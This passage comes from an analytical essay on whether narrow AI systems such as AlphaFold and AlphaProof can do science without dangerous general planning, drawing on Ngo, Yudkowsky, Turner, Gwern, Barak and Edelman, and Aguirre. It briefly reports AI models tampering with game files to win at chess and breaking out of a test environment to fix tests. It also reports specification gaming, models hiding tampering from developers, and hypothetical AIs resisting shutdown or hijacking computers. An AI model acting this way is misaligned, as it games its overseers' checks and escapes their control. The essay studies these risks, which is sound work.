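Others replied that no task is safe to give a strong enough optimizer. If told only to beat a grandmaster at chess, it might acquire more computing power to rule out errors, protect its servers so nobody could switch it off, or drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer is dangerous. But he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, and the first programs to beat grandmasters were nothing like such an optimizer.

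The objection also conflates strength with freedom of action. Yudkowsky expects the AI that kills people to be one that becomes more dangerous when somebody turns up a setting. He contrasted GPT-3, an early language model without such a setting, with MuZero, which can be made to search deeper. But when MuZero searches deeper at chess, it only finds better legal moves. The objection holds for a system that can act outside the game, but not for MuZero or AlphaZero, however long they search.

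Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that science and gaining power have much in common, like driving red cars and driving blue ones. He granted that science is easier in a broad sense, but predicted that people who don't know what the two skills share will overestimate how far AI can go in science without skill at gaining power. This follows only if the overlap is large, which he can't establish by pointing out a bias in other people's estimates. He admitted that he had not had much luck explaining what the overlap consists of.

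Ngo suggested that training could leave out some of what the two skills share. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at them, yet forget what it was doing after a week because its training had never required long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo said that one tenfold increase did not surprise him, though two would have surprised him a little.

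The later evidence differs by type of system. AlphaProof became very good at proofs without learning to act outside Lean, as Ngo expected of a theorem prover. General models fit Yudkowsky's picture better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared open models before and after further training, much of it probably on code, specification gaming also rose on tasks unrelated to code. This is only suggestive, because the training also made the models more capable, which could explain the increase. Still, a skill can spread only to things a system can represent and do, and AlphaProof's designers kept that range very narrow.

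### Three reasons why science is harder to confine than proof

Yudkowsky considered science much more problematic than theorem proving for three reasons: people have to judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it has to plan experiments. The first matters because an AI can raise its score by persuading the people who judge it.

The cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

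| Work | Who or what judges the result? | Does it require a model of the physical world? | Does the AI plan experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs | Lean | No | No |
| AlphaFold's structures | Laboratory measurements | Yes, of one kind of molecule | No |
| Claude's protein binders | Laboratory measurements | Yes | It chose which designs to submit for testing |
| Curing cancer | Doctors and regulators, using clinical trials | Yes | Someone has to |

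AlphaFold is the most useful of these for testing the second reason. It models part of the physical world very accurately, but there is no evidence that it models itself, its users or the laboratories that check its predictions. This supports Ngo's view that modeling the real world is "a very continuous variable", ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people moving around in bodies. He thought an AI might solve scientific problems without knowing much about itself, or even that it was an AI in training.

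Yudkowsky distinguished whether science requires an AI to model itself from whether engineers might build something so close to self-modeling that training produces it by accident. Ngo doubted that such accidents are likely, since self-modeling is built so deeply into living things that it probably takes a lot of selection to produce. He seems to be right about AlphaFold. But Claude didn't need an accident to learn about AI models and how companies train them, because the text it learned from describes both.

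They also disagreed about whether an AI can have just a little of the ability to plan effects in the world. Ngo thought it could, and that science requires far less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the underlying ability matters more than the amount. He said that making a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would be nearly as hard as making a hundred million, because almost all the difficulty lies in being able to make one.

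The comparison works for vaccines, but AlphaZero shows that the ability to plan can be limited to one domain. It is superb at working out the consequences of chess moves but cannot plan anything else. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this when he described an AI that reasons about cause and effect "across only this one preprogrammed domain". It is still unknown whether an equally limited planner could choose good experiments in biology. No narrow system from AlphaZero to AlphaProof had to choose one, so these systems do not test his third reason.

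### A narrow result that would matter enough

Yudkowsky responded to many of Ngo's examples by asking what anyone would do with such an AI. He expects that once AI becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, only a few groups will have it for the first three months to two years. He thinks one of them must use its AI in that time to stop everyone else from causing a disaster, which he calls a pivotal act. His usual example is building microscopic self-replicating machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says he doesn't plan to do this, and that it stands in for another act that would be easier to make safe.

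If a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, Yudkowsky would want researchers to pursue it at once, and he said the same of anything achievable by pattern recognition alone. If a rock were enough, he told Ngo, "I can build you a very safe rock." Ngo proposed having AI speed up alignment research, but Yudkowsky thought that would be more dangerous than designing the tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

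This demand is reasonable if one act has to save the world, but it changes the question. Whether AlphaFold solved a hard problem without open-ended planning does not depend on whether protein structures can prevent a catastrophe. Ngo was also much less certain about the short window. He expected the first uses of such AI to include creating great wealth and making many useful scientific advances, in a world that took the prospect of more powerful AI much more seriously. On that view, many modest narrow results could matter a lot.

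The cases should not reassure readers who accept Yudkowsky's window. To be reassured, those readers would need a formalizable problem whose solution would stop other people from building dangerous AI. Neither man named one, and nothing that AlphaFold, AlphaProof or the other narrow systems have produced comes close to such a solution.

### How a system selects its plan

Bensinger argues that the danger lies in the task itself, because most plans that achieve something very ambitious would kill everyone if somebody carried them out. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why AI systems might seek power, objects that this confuses two claims. The first, instrumental convergence, is that most goals an AI might have would favor similar actions, such as seeking power. The second, which he calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous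 behavior. Bensinger's argument from randomly sampled plans is about the second claim, although he presents it as the first.

Turner argues that neither claim follows from facts about the world alone. The world determines which plans would work, but something still has to select one. In an invented example, the plan most likely to cure a disease has a 90% chance of success and involves hijacking other people's computers. The best harmless plan has an 80% chance. The 10-percentage-point difference is the "alignment tax". An AI that always chooses the plan most likely to work hijacks the computers, while an AI that rules out such plans chooses the harmless one, though both have the same plans available. The danger lies entirely in the task only when no harmless plan can work, as with the goal of torturing everyone forever.

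Turner is right, as a point of logic, that nobody can say what "most" successful plans are like without deciding how much weight to give each plan. Bensinger's weighting by length is one such decision. But Bensinger adds a premise that current training methods will produce something similar, so given Turner's objection, the conclusion depends on that premise.

The chess experiment by Gerson and Aditya comes close to measuring both parts of Turner's account. The points deducted for a hint were, in effect, an alignment tax. Models tampered more as the tax rose, so the available options mattered. The model mattered too, since Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to tamper than GPT-5 under the same scoring rules. AlphaZero is an extreme case because it cannot form a plan to tamper, whatever the tax.

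One commenter thought Turner's objection too easy and compared the problem to a gas. Suppose particles move freely between two containers until someone closes a sliding door between them. With 100 particles, more than 55% end up on one side about 27% of the time. With 10,000, this happens less than once in 10^20 tries, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle and worked the door at the right moments could produce an uneven split, but the explanation still holds for a person who has no such device. Similarly, the fact that most programs able to achieve some feat would kill everyone might be a good rough explanation of why a particular AI does so, even if its builders could in principle have made a safe one.

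The commenter claimed only that "in principle" is too weak a reply, not that AI really is like the gas. That is fair, and the dispute then depends on how selective training is. AlphaFold's designers had the equivalent of the tracking device because they restricted its outputs to protein structures, so we can learn nothing about it from a count of all possible programs. The answer is less clear for general models. Their training favors results, teaches them to imitate human writing and discourages some misconduct, and nobody knows how these influences combine in a system far more capable than today's.

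Another critic illustrated the risk of reasoning from too broad a class. The number of children a stranger has is a whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory. Nearly all such numbers are above a million, yet nobody expects the stranger to have that many children. The critic argued that someone told that an AI builds football stadiums should likewise ask what stadium building requires, not what goal-pursuing systems in general tend to do. Defenders replied that humans already know how to build stadiums and can check the work. They said an AI would have more reason to seek power if it had to do something no human can do, or keep increasing a stadium's income forever. Both sides can be right, because the critic's task is below the threshold and the defenders' tasks are above it.

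### Tools, agents and specialists

Bensinger's prediction that general reasoners will come first relies heavily on the example of evolution, which produced brains capable of all the sciences without selecting for any of them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gives two other reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only predicts or advises and leaves the decisions to people, while an agent AI takes actions itself.

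The economic reason is that people slow things down. If human checks take half the time of each stock trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Users also tend to want results rather than advice. Drivers, for example, want directions only so they can reach their destination.

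Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose an AI has to locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, by learning whether particular numbers lie above or below it. It needs roughly a thousand random examples, but only ten if it picks each number to halve the remaining range. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which first learned by predicting human moves and became superhuman only when it played against itself. A more general argument is that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when not to act.

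The economic reason explains well why companies now build agents. The argument about learning is weaker evidence against narrow systems. Most of Gwern's examples are actions such as selecting training data, adjusting settings or deciding which part of an input to process, which a system can do without open-ended plan search. The same is true of AlphaGo's self-play, which consisted entirely of Go moves. AlphaFold set the standard in its field without choosing any of its own data. The argument that agents can imitate tools compares the best possible system of each kind, so it doesn't show which will solve a problem first.

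*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they control, the plan may put the AI itself in charge of the work, because the AI is one of those resources and probably the most capable. This is a real problem for tools that give general advice, but not for AlphaFold, which outputs only protein structures.

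Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue the opposite in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. A method does well when it suits the problems it is used on. If a system with limited resources also has to learn unrelated tasks, it has fewer resources for each, and learning one task can make it worse at another. AlphaFold is their main example, and they conclude that "the AI that folds our proteins" should not also fold our laundry.

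Hassabis, supported by Elon Musk, objected that LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers human brains extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

The theorem doesn't settle much, because nobody needs an AI that can solve every possible problem. Useful problems share physics, arithmetic and human language, so learning one often helps with another, as with the red and blue cars. Researchers have to test whether unrelated tasks interfere with each other, and the results so far are mixed. Specialized systems still lead at chess and at predicting protein structures without a template, but general models have overtaken AlphaProof at long formal proofs. Goldfeder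 and colleagues acknowledge that a general system might match specialized ones by developing specialized parts of its own, as the latest Claude models may have done for proteins.

Their proposal also conflicts less with Bensinger's prediction than it seems to. They want AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect it to benefit from a model of the world that supports planning. Bensinger would probably call that a general reasoner, even if it relied on many specialized modules. So they could be right about specialization, and he could still be right about what comes first.

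In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman focus more on how far ahead an AI's goals lie than on how many tasks it can do. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with a piece of software, a bridge design or a won game of chess. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term. They accept that someone may build powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt it would have a decisive advantage over people helped by AI with short-term goals.

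One of their reasons is that the world is chaotic. They expect intelligence to help less the further ahead a plan stretches, just as better weather models greatly improve tomorrow's forecast but barely improve one for a distant date. As evidence, they cite tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2.

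Another reason is that long tasks make it hard to learn from rewards. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of 100-step attempts then avoid every dead end, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do. AlphaZero could return to any position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. Barak and Edelman therefore expect companies to train AI on short tasks, and they argue that such training gives it no reason to develop distant goals. If a coding AI gets a separate score for each task, it gains nothing in training by writing a faulty test now that would make a later task easier to pass.

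The Swedish figures are weak evidence, because companies also choose their leaders for experience and other qualities that the tests did not measure. The calculation about dead ends is sound, but rewards for intermediate steps can reduce the problem. A reader of the essay pointed out that science often depends on long-term programs. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was not obvious that it would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Finding a proof may take years of strategy, even though the finished proof is easy to judge on its own merits.

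AI's biggest successes in mathematics and protein design fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that its power will lie in products people can evaluate. But an AI with a short-term goal can still break the rules. o1-preview altered a game's files to win at chess, which is one of Barak and Edelman's own examples of a short-term goal.

Another reader worried about how developers would respond when they later discovered such tampering. If they train the AI not to do it again, the AI may stop tampering, or it may only avoid tampering that they would notice. An AI that does the latter has to think further ahead than the original task required. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this is easier than aligning an AI that has such goals by design.

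### Choosing to build narrow systems

What companies will build first is a separate question from what governments should let them build. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of these traits, and thinks they could transform medicine and speed up science. In his view, more autonomous systems could come later if humanity as a whole decided that it understood them well enough.

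Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so nobody would have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He thinks the limits could be enforced because only a few companies make the specialized chips.

Gwern's economic argument does not defeat this proposal. If markets favor agents, narrow tools will need the help of law. The same argument implies that a country adopting such a law alone could fall behind, and Aguirre accepts that lasting limits would require international agreements. Bensinger's prediction is also compatible with the proposal, since it concerns what people will find ways to build first, not what a government could forbid.

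The cases do make it hard to decide where to draw the lines. Computing power is a poor measure of how narrow a system is, since AlphaProof needed a lot of it but can only search for proofs. The liability rule fits the danger better, but applying it would mean classifying Anthropic's second Fermat project, in which general agents worked in a restricted environment without a researcher directing them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such restrictions make a general model a tool, and who checks that they hold.

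MIRI's researchers don't oppose narrow AI as such, and *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* allows that some narrow research systems could be useful and safe. They are much more skeptical about turning general models into tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. It says that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that companies want this because their customers want agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

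These examples involve language models that could already take many kinds of action. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to be more effective too, but it showed no sign of taking initiative. So the argument is a reason to distrust general models that companies describe as tools, but not AlphaFold.

In 2023, Bensinger listed some checks that a safe general system would require. Engineers would need to look inside an AI that was designing tiny machines and verify that it was thinking only about a particular room, or that it could not think about humans at all. He saw no clear way to do this. AlphaFold's users have never needed such a check because its inputs and outputs are so limited.
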